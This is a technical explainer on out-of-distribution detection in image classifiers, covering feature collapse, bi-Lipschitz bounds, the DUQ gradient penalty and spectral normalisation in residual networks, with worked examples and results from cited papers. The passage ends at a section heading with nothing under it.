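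The guarantee against false alarms also requires new ID inputs to be close to training inputs. Two photographs of frogs can differ in almost every pixel, and their features can then be far apart without violating the upper bound.

### From training examples to centroids

The bounds concern distances between pairs of inputs, but a centroid is an average of feature vectors and might not be the feature vector of any input. The guarantee applies to distances from a centroid only if the training examples of each class have features close to their centroid.

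Suppose the features of every training example lie within a radius $r$ of their class centroid. If an input is at distance $\delta$ from its nearest training example, then by the triangle inequality its features are at most $K_U\delta+r$ from that example's centroid and at least $K_L\delta-r$ from every centroid. With the earlier constants, a threshold of 3 and $r=1$, the detector is certain to accept inputs within 1 of a training example and to flag those more than 8 from every training example. The limits were 1.5 and 6 before, so the uncertain zone has widened.

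More compact classes would reduce $r$, but sensitivity limits how compact they can be. If two training frogs are 20 apart in input space and $K_L=0.5$, their features must be at least 10 apart. No centroid can be closer than 5 to both, so a detector that accepts both needs a threshold of at least 5. Even if another frog's features sit exactly on the centroid, the lower bound guarantees detection only for inputs more than 10 away from that frog in input space.

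The full two-sided condition thus conflicts with the tendency of classes to gather around their centres. It is also stronger than a detector strictly needs, which is for the map to keep OOD inputs away from ID ones. A classifier could map every frog to one point, which sets $K_L$ to zero, and still support perfect detection if all OOD inputs landed elsewhere. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) accordingly distinguish neural collapse, in which the variation within each training class vanishes, from feature collapse. The lower bound requires separation between all pairs of inputs because the OOD inputs are unknown during training.

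The choice of distance in feature space also changes the constants. With the standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 from the previous section's example, bounds of 0.5 and 2 on Euclidean distance would only guarantee bounds of 0.25 and 4 on Mahalanobis distance, so the ratio between the bounds rises from 4 to 16. Dividing each feature vector by its length, as Mahalanobis++ does, can remove the lower bound, because vectors that point in the same direction become identical. Mahalanobis++ still detects OOD images well on many networks, which is a reason not to treat the bi-Lipschitz condition as a requirement for good detection.

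### Why classification training encourages collapse

In the first section's toy problem, the label depends only on $x_1$. The map $h(x)=x_1$ is smooth, with $K_U=1$, but it gives (1, 0) and (1, 1000) the same features. The map $(x_1,\,0.5x_2)$ would place these points 500 apart, but it would not improve the predictions, so the classification loss does not favor it.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated this kind of loss on real images. They trained an invertible network, whose input can be reconstructed exactly from its full output. On ImageNet, the classifier used 1,000 of these outputs as logits and ignored the rest. They combined the logits of one image with the ignored outputs of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first.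 The network had kept the information needed to tell the images apart until the classifier discarded the other outputs, so a detector could distinguish them using the full output but not using only the logits. A gradient-based search produced similar failures in an ordinary ResNet-152.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which penalises low probability on the correct label. It rewards features that help predict the label but doesn't require the network to represent everything in the image that bears on the class. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and tested whether it could detect dogs. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without the features that distinguish cats from dogs. Mahalanobis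 distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily.

These examples show that training may have no reason to keep a difference, which is weaker than having a reason to discard it. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue for the stronger claim in the case of networks that see only one kind of image, such as X-rays. They divide an input into class features $x_y$, which determine the label during training, and independent domain features $x_d$, which identify the kind of image. Their theorem assumes that training minimises

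$$\mathcal{L}=I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y),$$

where $z$ is the feature vector and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term penalises all information that the features carry about the input, and the second rewards information about the label. Since every training image comes from the same domain, domain features do not help predict the label. Keeping them increases the penalty without earning any reward, so the best solution that still predicts the labels has $I(x_d;z)=0$.

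Yang and colleagues' proof that this collapse is inevitable depends on the first term, which ordinary cross-entropy does not contain. They acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice, and their experiments suggest it did not. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on single-domain datasets had a false positive rate of 38.9% on images from other domains. That is poor, given how different the images look, but random scoring would give 95%, so the features must have kept some information about the domain.

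With KNN on the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network not trained on the labels, the rate fell to 0.9% on images from other domains but was 79.7% on new classes within the same domain, against 61.8% for the trained ResNet. The two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining, so label training may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result shows that features can preserve differences between domains very well and be poor at separating new classes from old ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) also links training on one domain to a loss of information. It describes a particularly severe form of dimensional collapse, a reduction in the number of directions in which features vary.

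Some training objectives directly reward collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that feed their features into a Gaussian process. Part of the objective penalises the determinant of the matrix of similarities between training examples. The determinant shrinks as feature vectors become more alike, so the network can reduce the penalty by moving them together.

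In a two-dimensional illustration, an unconstrained network mapped the whole plane almost onto a single line, and a point far from both classes landed on top of one of them. A network like this can classify accurately and still fail to detect OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, SV-DKL, which uses an unconstrained network, classified 93.6% of the ID images correctly, but its AUROC was 0.498, about chance. With a bi-Lipschitz constraint, the AUROC was 0.959, but the constrained network was a Wide ResNet and the unconstrained one a VGG-19, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint.

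### Which differences should the map preserve?

Whether a detector should flag (1, 1000) depends on what $x_2$ represents. In the bi-Lipschitz condition, the choice of $d$ determines whether differences in $x_2$ count. The map $h(x)=x_1$ violates the lower bound if $d$ includes $x_2$, but preserves distances exactly if $d$ is $|x_1-x_1'|$.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) notes that a suitable $d$ for images would have to capture differences in meaning and is generally not easy to define. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) observes that spectral normalisation, a common way of limiting stretching by rescaling weights, uses Euclidean distance in practice. The paper warns that a poor choice of distance can make the map discard useful information or react too strongly to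 irrelevant changes.

The frog photograph from the first section illustrates the difficulty. Brightening the whole image moved it 5.5 in pixel distance, while changing a small patch enough to alter its content moved it 5.2. With $K_L=0.5$ and $K_U=2$, the feature distance can be anywhere from 2.75 to 11 for the brightening and from 2.6 to 10.4 for the patch change. The bounds allow almost the same range for both, although a detector should be insensitive to the brightening and may need to respond to the patch change.

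Liu and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that the upper bound keeps features from changing too much under meaningless noise, that the lower bound keeps meaningfully different inputs apart, and that together they usually preserve a meaningful distance. This would follow if meaningful changes were large and meaningless ones small, but the frog example shows that pixel distance does not ensure this. A lower bound in pixel distance also might not separate the dogs from the cats in Li and colleagues' experiment, since a photograph of a dog can be at least as close to a cat photograph as another cat photograph is.

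Preserving irrelevant differences can also make a classifier less reliable. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) trained networks on ordinary MNIST digits and tested them on coloured ones. Bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced feature collapse but also reduced accuracy on the coloured digits. They attribute this loss to the constraints forcing the network to represent colour, which is irrelevant to a digit's identity. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suggest building an invariance into the network when the designer knows that a difference is irrelevant, as convolutional layers do for shifts in an object's position.

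No single ranking of features suits every kind of OOD input. Li and colleagues chose the directions in feature space that best separated ImageNet from a given OOD dataset. Computing Mahalanobis distance using only these directions raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average across four networks. But the directions that worked best for one dataset of new object classes made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Choosing the directions also required OOD examples, which a real detector does not have.

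Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier trained only on ID data for OOD detection is fundamentally misguided. They also trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features directly, and even this could not fully separate the harder datasets. The experiment does not establish their claim that the remaining error is irreducible for every feature-based method, because a distance-based detector can draw curved boundaries, while a linear classifier can only draw flat ones. Their results do support the narrower conclusion that training on ID labels alone cannot guarantee that the features contain the information a detector needs to tell ID from OOD inputs.

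### Is distance awareness necessary?

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin et al., 2020) argues that a model must be distance aware to estimate its uncertainty well. It treats prediction as a game in which the model assigns probabilities to $K$ labels and, on OOD inputs, an adversary chooses the true label to maximize the model's error.

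One measure of that error is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector that has 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. If the true label is $k$, the score is

$$B=\sum_j p_j^2-2p_k+1.$$

The adversary chooses the label with the smallest probability, which is at most $1/K$. The sum of squares is at least $1/K$, so the worst score is at least $1-1/K$, and only equal probabilities achieve that minimum. With ten classes, equal probabilities always score 0.9, while a model that gives one label 90% and divides the rest evenly can score as high as 1.79.

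On ID inputs, the model should use what it has learned. The best overall prediction is therefore a mixture:

$$p(y\mid x)=P(\text{ID}\mid x)\,p_{\text{ID}}(y\mid x)+P(\text{OOD}\mid x)\,\frac{1}{K}.$$

If the classifier gives "frog" 90% but the input has only a 20% chance of being ID, the model should report $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1=26\%$. Liu and colleagues prove that the same strategy is optimal for a broad family of scores, including the logarithmic score. They argue that estimating $P(\text{ID}\mid x)$ requires a good notion of distance from the training data, so distance awareness is necessary.

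The calculation is correct under its assumptions, but they are strong. In the 2022 version of the argument, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that equal probabilities are a conservative choice. This choice is optimal when the adversary can choose any label and the classes differ enough in meaning that confusing them is a serious error. The situation is less adverse when a CIFAR-10 classifier is shown a pickup truck from CIFAR-100. If "truck" counts as correct, a 90% prediction of "truck" scores 0.01, while equal probabilities score 0.9. For a house number, none of the ten labels is correct, so the score cannot be computed. A separate detector that rejects the image avoids this problem without changing the classifier's probabilities.

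The step from the mixture to distance is also informal. The formula requires the probability that an input is ID, and distance is only one way to estimate it. If every ID image carried a hospital's watermark and no OOD image did, a detector could identify the ID images perfectly by checking for the watermark, without measuring distance to the training data. Distance is a reasonable guide when nothing else distinguishes the two sources, but the proof does not require it.

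The formal definition of distance awareness has a further flaw. It requires uncertainty to rise with a particular measure of distance from the training data, which in the 2020 version is the average squared distance to all training examples. For Euclidean distance,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-x'\|^2=\|x-m\|^2+\text{constant},$$

where $m$ is the mean of the whole training set. The definition therefore depends only on distance from that one point. Suppose half the training examples are at −5 and half at 5. The empty midpoint has an average squared distance of 25, while each training location has 50. A model that followed the definition would be more certain at the midpoint, where it has seen nothing, than at the training examples themselves.

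The 2022 version averages the distances without squaring them, which does not solve the problem. In the same example, the average distance is 5 at the midpoint and at both training locations. If three classes of equal size are at the corners of a triangle with sides of 10, the average distance is 5.8 at the empty centre and 6.7 at each corner, so the centre again counts as closer to the data.

Both versions cite the Gaussian process with an RBF kernel as a model that satisfies the definition. But its uncertainty is sensible here because it does not follow average distance. It is low near training examples and high in wide gaps between them. Replacing the average with the distance to the nearest training example would fix the definition in these cases. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) repeats the squared version but calls distance awareness "beneficial"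 rather than necessary, a weaker claim that the argument supports better.

Even with nearest-example distance, the claim depends on Liu and colleagues' requirement that the input metric be "suitable". If suitability may depend on which inputs are ID, one could set the distance between two inputs to zero when both are ID or both are OOD, and to one otherwise. Every perfect detector would then be distance aware by definition. With pixel distance, the claim is not trivial, but an ID image can be far from every training image and an OOD image can be close to a training image. A bi-Lipschitz map would preserve those misleading distances in feature space, up to the factors $K_L$ and $K_U$.

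## Can a gradient penalty repair a centroid detector?

A post hoc detector uses the features of an already trained network. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the training instead. It replaces the softmax layer with distances to class centroids and adds a gradient penalty, a loss term meant to keep the network sensitive to changes in its input.

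### Training a network on distances

DUQ is a radial basis function (RBF) network, so each of its outputs decays with distance from a centre. According to *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Khanna, Ling and colleagues, 2025), such networks became popular in the 1990s, when they usually had one layer and centres chosen by clustering. Some early convolutional networks also had RBF outputs, but researchers soon preferred softmax because the RBF centroids were unstable and the gradients became too small to learn from.

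For each class $c$, DUQ computes a kernel value between 0 and 1:

$$K_c(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\|W_c h(x)-e_c\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $e_c$ is the class centroid, $n$ is its number of coordinates, $W_c$ is a learned matrix that lets each class weight the features differently, and $\sigma$ is a length scale that sets how quickly the kernel decays. With $\sigma=0.1$, an image that is 0.1 away from the centroid in every coordinate has a kernel value of 0.61, and one that is 0.3 away has a value of 0.01. The network predicts the class with the largest kernel value. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) gives the uncertainty as one minus that value. Unlike softmax probabilities, the kernel values need not sum to one, so an image of a house number can score close to zero for all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

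The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With $y_c=1$ for the correct class and 0 for the others,

$$L=-\sum_c\big[y_c\log K_c+(1-y_c)\log(1-K_c)\big].$$

For the correct class, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves the squared distance to the centroid divided by $2\sigma^2$. The pull towards the correct centroid therefore grows with distance, which removes the old problem of vanishing gradients. For the other classes, the loss pushes the image away from their centroids only while it is close. A wrong class with a kernel value of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a value of 0.01 adds 0.01.

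The centroids themselves do not follow the gradient of this loss. After each batch, which contains $b_c$ images of class $c$, DUQ updates a running count and a running sum, and divides one by the other:

$$N_c\leftarrow\gamma N_c+(1-\gamma)b_c,\qquad m_c\leftarrow\gamma m_c+(1-\gamma)\sum_i W_c h(x_i),\qquad e_c=\frac{m_c}{N_c}.$$

The decay rate $\gamma$ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999. At 0.999, a batch loses half its influence after about 700 more batches, so the centroids move slowly. They would still drift outwards indefinitely because the loss keeps pushing classes apart, so van Amersfoort and colleagues penalise large network weights to stop the drift. On FashionMNIST, DUQ without the gradient penalty matched an ordinary softmax network at 92.4% accuracy, so these changes were enough to train an RBF network on ten classes.

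### One-sided and two-sided penalties

The loss so far only concerns where training images land. To influence what happens around them, DUQ adds up the kernel values, $S(x)=\sum_c K_c(x)$, and penalises the gradient of this sum with respect to the input:

$$\lambda\left(\|\nabla_x S(x)\|^2-1\right)^2.$$

This penalty is two-sided. It is $4\lambda$ when the squared gradient norm is 3 and $0.64\lambda$ when the squared norm is 0.2. A one-sided penalty, $\lambda\max(0,\|\nabla_x S(x)\|^2-1)$, would be $2\lambda$ in the first case and zero in the second. The one-sided penalty encourages smoothness by discouraging the output from changing too fast, but it doesn't encourage sensitivity, because it permits the output not to change at all.

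The two-sided form comes from work on generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images by competing with a second that judges them. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) gave little evidence for preferring it. The two-sided penalty did better in 100 trials and the one-sided penalty in 77, a difference that was not statistically significant. Later work on these networks favoured the one-sided version.

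For DUQ, the main evidence comes from two moons, a dataset of two interlocking crescents. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a small network on 1,000 points and mapped its uncertainty over the surrounding plane. Without a penalty, certainty was also high in large areas far from the data, and the one-sided penalty did not improve this. With the two-sided penalty, certainty was high on the crescents and low everywhere else, including the gap between them. A Gaussian process can produce the same pattern, but a deep ensemble could not. The result required a small length scale, between 0.05 and 0.5, even though accuracy was the same at other settings.

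### Results on images

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the penalty with $\lambda=0.5$ raised the AUROC of DUQ with a ResNet-18 from 0.861 to 0.927. An ordinary softmax network had 0.906, so DUQ was worse than softmax confidence without the penalty and better with it. The advantage over softmax was only 0.021, and the reported variation was 0.013 for DUQ and 0.007 for softmax. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%.

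With the penalty, most CIFAR-10 images had kernel values close to 1, while the SVHN values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. Many SVHN images were therefore far from every centroid, but some were still near a centroid.

On FashionMNIST against MNIST, almost all of the improvement came from the centroids. A softmax network with the same architecture had an AUROC of 0.843, and an ensemble of five had 0.861. DUQ reached 0.948 without the penalty. The table shows the effect of increasing the penalty weight. NotMNIST is a set of letters in unusual typefaces.

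| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Accuracy | AUROC, NotMNIST | AUROC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 0.944 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

A weak penalty raised the AUROC on MNIST by 0.007, about as much as it varies between runs. Strong penalties lowered it to about 0.93, worse than with no penalty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the penalty helps more on CIFAR-10 because images within a class vary more, which makes the network more likely to collapse them onto the centroid.

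The penalty slows training because it requires differentiating through a gradient. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training set took 103 seconds with the penalty, 27 without it and 21 for a softmax network. An ensemble of five softmax networks would take 105 seconds, so DUQ saves almost no training time. After training, DUQ runs about four times faster than the ensemble because it needs only one network.

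### Choosing the weight without OOD data

Accuracy tends to fall as $\lambda$ rises, so choosing the weight by validation accuracy would favour little or no penalty. When Postels and colleagues tuned DUQ on MNIST and FashionMNIST by validation loss, the best weight in their grid was zero. Choosing the weight by AUROC on the OOD test set would repeat the mistake that critics found in the original Mahalanobis detector.

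For FashionMNIST, van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore picked $\lambda$ by its AUROC on NotMNIST and then tested on MNIST. They note that the best weight was the same for both datasets. But in the table, weights of 0.05 and 0.5 tied at 0.946 on NotMNIST. Choosing the other weight would have given 0.932 on MNIST, below the score with no penalty.

For CIFAR-10, they used no OOD data. They chose the penalty weight at which uncertainty best separated correctly classified validation images from misclassified ones. This is more realistic, since nobody can collect examples of, say, a disease that has not yet appeared. It worked when SVHN was the OOD dataset, but it relies on a weight that suits detecting misclassified images also suiting OOD detection. In the comparison described above, Krumpl and colleagues later found that distance scores can detect OOD images fairly well and still be poor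 at detecting the classifier's own errors.

### What the penalty leaves free

The gradient penalty controls much less than a bi-Lipschitz condition, which requires the feature map to keep every pair of different inputs apart. $S$ is a single number, so its gradient at any image points in a single direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and small changes in the other 3,071 independent directions leave $S$ unchanged to first order, whether or not the features change.

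The earlier toy problem, in which the label depends only on $x_1$, shows that the penalty does not rule out complete collapse. If the feature map is $h(x)=x_1$, the gradient of $S$ has the form $(S'(x_1),\,0)$. Its length can be 1 at a training point, making the penalty zero there, even though (1, 0) and (1, 1000) have identical features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative, note that the penalty has no effect in directions at right angles to the gradient, and say that collapse still seems mathematically possible.

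Training also evaluates the penalty only at training images, so it does not directly constrain the network around an image of a house number. Limiting how features change over small steps also does not ensure that distant inputs stay apart in feature space. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, add that a penalty is only one term in the loss. The trained network may therefore violate the condition even where the penalty applies, with no bound on the size of the violation.

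Why, then, does the penalty help at all? Part of the answer may lie in how it interacts with the classification loss. Let $r$ be the root-mean-square deviation of an image's transformed features from its centroid, and suppose that the other kernels are negligible. Then

$$\|\nabla_x S\|=\frac{r}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}\,\|\nabla_x r\|.$$

The classification loss makes $r$ small, which shrinks the gradient, and the penalty pushes the gradient back towards 1. With $\sigma=0.1$, an image at $r=0.02$ meets the target if $\|\nabla_x r\|$ is about 0.5, and one at $r=0.005$ needs about 2. So the more tightly a class clusters around its centroid, the more sensitive $r$ has to be to changes in the image. This encourages sensitivity in at least one direction around each training image. But the network can also meet the target by leaving the image a little farther from its centroid, without becoming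 more sensitive.

Two moons is an unusually favourable test because its inputs have only two dimensions, so controlling one direction leaves only one other uncontrolled. The improvement on CIFAR-10 is better evidence that the penalty is useful, but it does not show that the feature map preserves distances.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried applying the penalty directly to the features and separately to each kernel value, both of which are closer to the theory. The full Jacobian took too much computation, so they estimated its size from random projections. This gave good but inconsistent results on two moons and unsatisfactory results on larger datasets. They also tried a feature map built from invertible layers, which cannot map two different inputs to the same features. It worked on two moons, but on larger images it needed too much memory, and they could not get both good accuracy and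 good uncertainty estimates from it. They kept the penalty on $S$ because it was less noisy in practice.

### Failures with more classes and deeper networks

DUQ did not converge when Postels and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100. They attribute this to the centroids, which become very noisy with 100 classes and few images per class. A batch of 128 images contains an average of about 13 images per class for CIFAR-10 but only 1.3 for CIFAR-100, where a given class is missing from more than a quarter of batches. DUQ also failed to converge on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel.

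Liu and colleagues found that the gradient penalty restricted the network too much on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100 and could make training deep residual networks unstable.

Liu and colleagues argued in 2020 that forcing a residual block's gradient norm to be 1 can make the block copy its input. The block computes $x+g(x)$, where $g$ is the learned correction, and the constraint can push $g$ towards zero. This is a good objection to penalising each block, but DUQ penalises only the gradient of the final sum. Individual blocks can still stretch or shrink their inputs as long as that sum has the right gradient, so the argument does not show that DUQ's blocks end up copying their inputs.

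Li and Košecká (2021) had similar trouble in *Uncertainty Aware Proposal Segmentation for Unknown Object Detection*, where they used an RBF network to find unknown objects in street scenes. Computing the penalty for every pixel made the loss explode. The penalty also conflicted with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the whole batch. In a two-dimensional test, the penalty reduced the number of OOD points the network confidently accepted, but adding batch normalisation raised that number again. The conflict may depend on the setting, since van Amersfoort and colleagues used batch normalisation in their FashionMNIST network.

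### Attempts at repair

Li and Košecká dropped the penalty and used pixels on the boundaries between objects and background as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. DUQ's loss makes this easy because a label can be zero for every class. The network learns to place boundary pixels far from all centroids. In the two-dimensional test, this left only the middle of each class with high confidence. The method needs no outside OOD data, but it trains the network on only one kind of outlier and does not limit how the feature map represents others.

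Kinoshita and Toyoizumi kept DUQ's centroids and replaced the penalised network with one that is bi-Lipschitz by construction. Their network computes

$$f(x)=\arg\max_y\{\langle y,x\rangle-F(y)\}+\alpha x,$$

where $F$ is a learned convex function whose curvature is at least $1/\beta$ everywhere. In one dimension, with $F(y)=ky^2/2$ and $k\ge 1/\beta$, the maximum is at $y=x/k$, so $f(x)=(1/k+\alpha)x$. The slope is always between $\alpha$ and $\alpha+\beta$. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi prove that the same limits hold for stretching in any number of dimensions, so two settings control the whole network. The price is an optimisation problem inside every forward pass, and a network that can represent only gradients of convex functions.

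With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=4$, this version of DUQ produced a tighter region of certainty around the two moons than the original. With FashionMNIST as ID, it raised the AUROC from 0.862 to 0.896 on MNIST and from 0.900 to 0.964 on NotMNIST, with slightly better accuracy. However, the image experiments used $\alpha=0$, which guarantees an upper bound on stretching but no positive lower bound on shrinking, so guaranteed sensitivity cannot explain the gains. The baseline was also weak, since the original DUQ experiments had reached 0.955 on MNIST with a convolutional network.

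Khanna and colleagues object instead to DUQ's use of a single RBF layer, because the ordinary layers below it can collapse the features before it measures any distance. They stacked four or five RBF layers and trained them, including the centroids, by ordinary gradient descent. With stacked layers, the network tended to represent one class by the zero vector, which is also where inputs far from every centroid end up. They added a factor that carries low kernel values forward from layer to layer, so that an input far from all centroids in an early layer cannot regain high confidence later. The repeated multiplication makes gradients vanish in deep networks, so for large datasets they used the RBF layers only on top of frozen, pretrained features.

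In this form, RBF outputs no longer failed with many classes. With DINOv2 features, the network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 79% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, close to ordinary classifiers on the same features. DUQ's failure on CIFAR-100 is therefore not inherent to RBF outputs, although training on fixed features is an easier problem. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the network's AUROC on near-OOD images was 0.960, compared with 0.867 for softmax confidence. But relative Mahalanobis distance, which needs no special output layer, reached 0.983 on the same features and also did better in every other DINOv2 comparison.

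DUQ remains in use as a baseline. The software library *probly* (2026) implements it with a length scale of 0.1, a decay rate of 0.999 and a penalty weight of 0.5, the values used in the original CIFAR-10 experiments. However, in their 2021 paper on feature collapse, DUQ's inventors, van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation in a residual network. They describe the penalty as a soft constraint that is slow to compute, difficult to optimise and sensitive to its weight.

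## How does spectral normalisation limit the distortion of distances?

Spectral normalisation rescales a layer's weights during training so that the layer cannot increase the distance between two inputs by more than a chosen factor. This limit depends only on the weights, so it also holds for inputs unlike any training image. A gradient penalty evaluated at training images cannot ensure this. Spectral normalisation alone gives only an upper bound on the distance between outputs relative to the distance between inputs, but combined with residual blocks it can also give a lower bound.

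### The largest singular value and how to estimate it

A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, adds an offset and applies ReLU. The offset cancels when one output is subtracted from another, and ReLU never increases the gap between two numbers. The layer therefore stretches distances by at most the largest singular value of $W$, written $\sigma$, which is the greatest length that $Wv$ can have when $v$ has length 1. For example,

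$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

has singular values 6.71 and 2.24, so it can stretch a distance by up to 6.71.

Computing every singular value of every layer at every training step would be slow. Power iteration estimates only the largest. It starts from any vector $v$ of length 1 and repeats two multiplications:

$$u\leftarrow\frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|},\qquad v\leftarrow\frac{W^\top u}{\|W^\top u\|},\qquad \hat\sigma=\|Wv\|.$$

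Each round multiplies the component of $v$ along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. In the example, the squares are 45 and 5, so the component along the dominant direction grows by a factor of 9 relative to the other in each round. Starting from $v=(1,0)$, $\|Wv\|$ is 5 at first, 6.67 after one round and 6.71 after two. The weights change little between training steps, so each step can start from the previous step's $v$, and Liu and colleagues found one round per step sufficient.

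The rescaling applies only when the estimate exceeds the chosen limit $c$:

$$W\leftarrow\begin{cases}c\,W/\hat\sigma & \text{if }\hat\sigma>c,\\ W&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $c=0.95$, the singular values in the example fall from 6.71 and 2.24 to 0.95 and 0.32. Both shrink in the same proportion, and a singular value of zero would stay at zero, so the rescaling does not stop a layer from flattening some directions completely. The estimate approaches $\sigma$ from below, so an estimate that is still too low leaves the weights too large. Using the starting estimate of 5 would give a largest singular value of 1.27 instead of 0.95.

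### Convolutions and batch normalisation

Most layers in an image network are convolutions, which apply one small set of weights, the kernel, to every patch of the image. The easy way to normalise a 3-by-3 kernel is to flatten it into a matrix with one row per output channel and nine columns per input channel. But that matrix acts on a single patch, and neighbouring patches overlap. Each pixel can appear in nine patches, so the squared lengths of all the patches add up to as much as nine times the squared length of the image. The whole convolution can therefore stretch distances by up to $\sqrt9=3$ times as much as the flattened matrix.

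Suppose an image has one channel and the convolution's nine weights are all 1/3. The flattened kernel is a single row with Euclidean norm 1, so normalising it with $c=1$ leaves it unchanged. Yet for a uniform grey image, every output pixel away from the edges is three times the input value. The convolution therefore nearly triples the distance between two grey images of different brightness.

Normalising the convolution itself avoids this error. Power iteration works as before, with the convolution in place of multiplication by $W$ and its transpose in place of $W^\top$. In their 2021 paper on feature collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues say that power iteration can be exact for fully connected layers and 1-by-1 convolutions. For larger kernels they use an approximation that can underestimate the true norm. Liu and colleagues also say that their method does not control the norm of a convolution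 precisely. They suspect this is partly why their image networks needed a limit of $c=6$ to stay accurate, while 0.95 was enough for fully connected layers.

Batch normalisation can undo the limit as well. It divides each channel by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma$, so it stretches distances by up to the largest value of $|\gamma|/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}}$ across channels. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that this ratio exceeded 1 in 95% of channels in ordinary Wide ResNets and reached about 12. A convolution limited to 0.95 and followed by such a layer could stretch a distance by a factor of about 11.4. They therefore normalise the batch normalisation layers too, whereas Liu and colleagues normalise only the convolutions.

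### Why residual blocks also give a lower bound

A residual block computes $f(x)=x+g(x)$, where $g$ is the learned correction. Suppose $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\alpha<1$, so that for any two inputs $\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le\alpha\|x-x'\|$. The triangle inequality gives the upper bound directly:

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le\|x-x'\|+\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le(1+\alpha)\|x-x'\|.$$

For the lower bound, write the input difference as the output difference minus the change in the correction:

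$$\|x-x'\|\le\|f(x)-f(x')\|+\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le\|f(x)-f(x')\|+\alpha\|x-x'\|.$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $(1-\alpha)\|x-x'\|\le\|f(x)-f(x')\|$. The block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input, and when $\alpha<1$ the correction varies too little to cancel the difference between two inputs. With $\alpha=0.5$, inputs 10 apart have outputs between 5 and 15 apart. With $\alpha=1$, the correction could be $g(x)=-x$, which would send every input to zero. The theorem by Liu and colleagues, as stated, allows $\alpha=1$, but the lower bound is then zero and doesn't guarantee that different inputs have different outputs.

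Each block's output is the next block's input, so the factors multiply. After $L$ blocks,

$$(1-\alpha)^L\,\|x-x'\|\le\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le(1+\alpha)^L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

For ten blocks, the bounds depend heavily on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,000 |
| 0.9 | $10^{-10}$ | 613 | $6\times10^{12}$ |

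A detector could rely on the bounds with $\alpha=0.1$, but with $\alpha=0.9$ they guarantee almost nothing. An all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image are 55 apart, the greatest distance possible, and the lower bound only guarantees that their features are at least $5.5\times10^{-9}$ apart. For the upper bound to be 4 times the lower bound, as in the earlier example with bounds of 0.5 and 2, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.07.

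A limit that looks strict for each layer can still produce the case in the last row of the table. The correction in a block often contains two layers, and their limits multiply, so two layers with $c=0.95$ give $\alpha\approx0.90$. If $c$ is much lower, the correction becomes so weak that the block does little more than copy its input. Liu and colleagues recommend trying several limits and keeping the smallest one at which the network still predicts as well as before. This needs no OOD data, unlike the choice of penalty weight for FashionMNIST in DUQ, but it selects for accuracy rather than for a particular bound on distances.

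### The objection that the bounds are too loose

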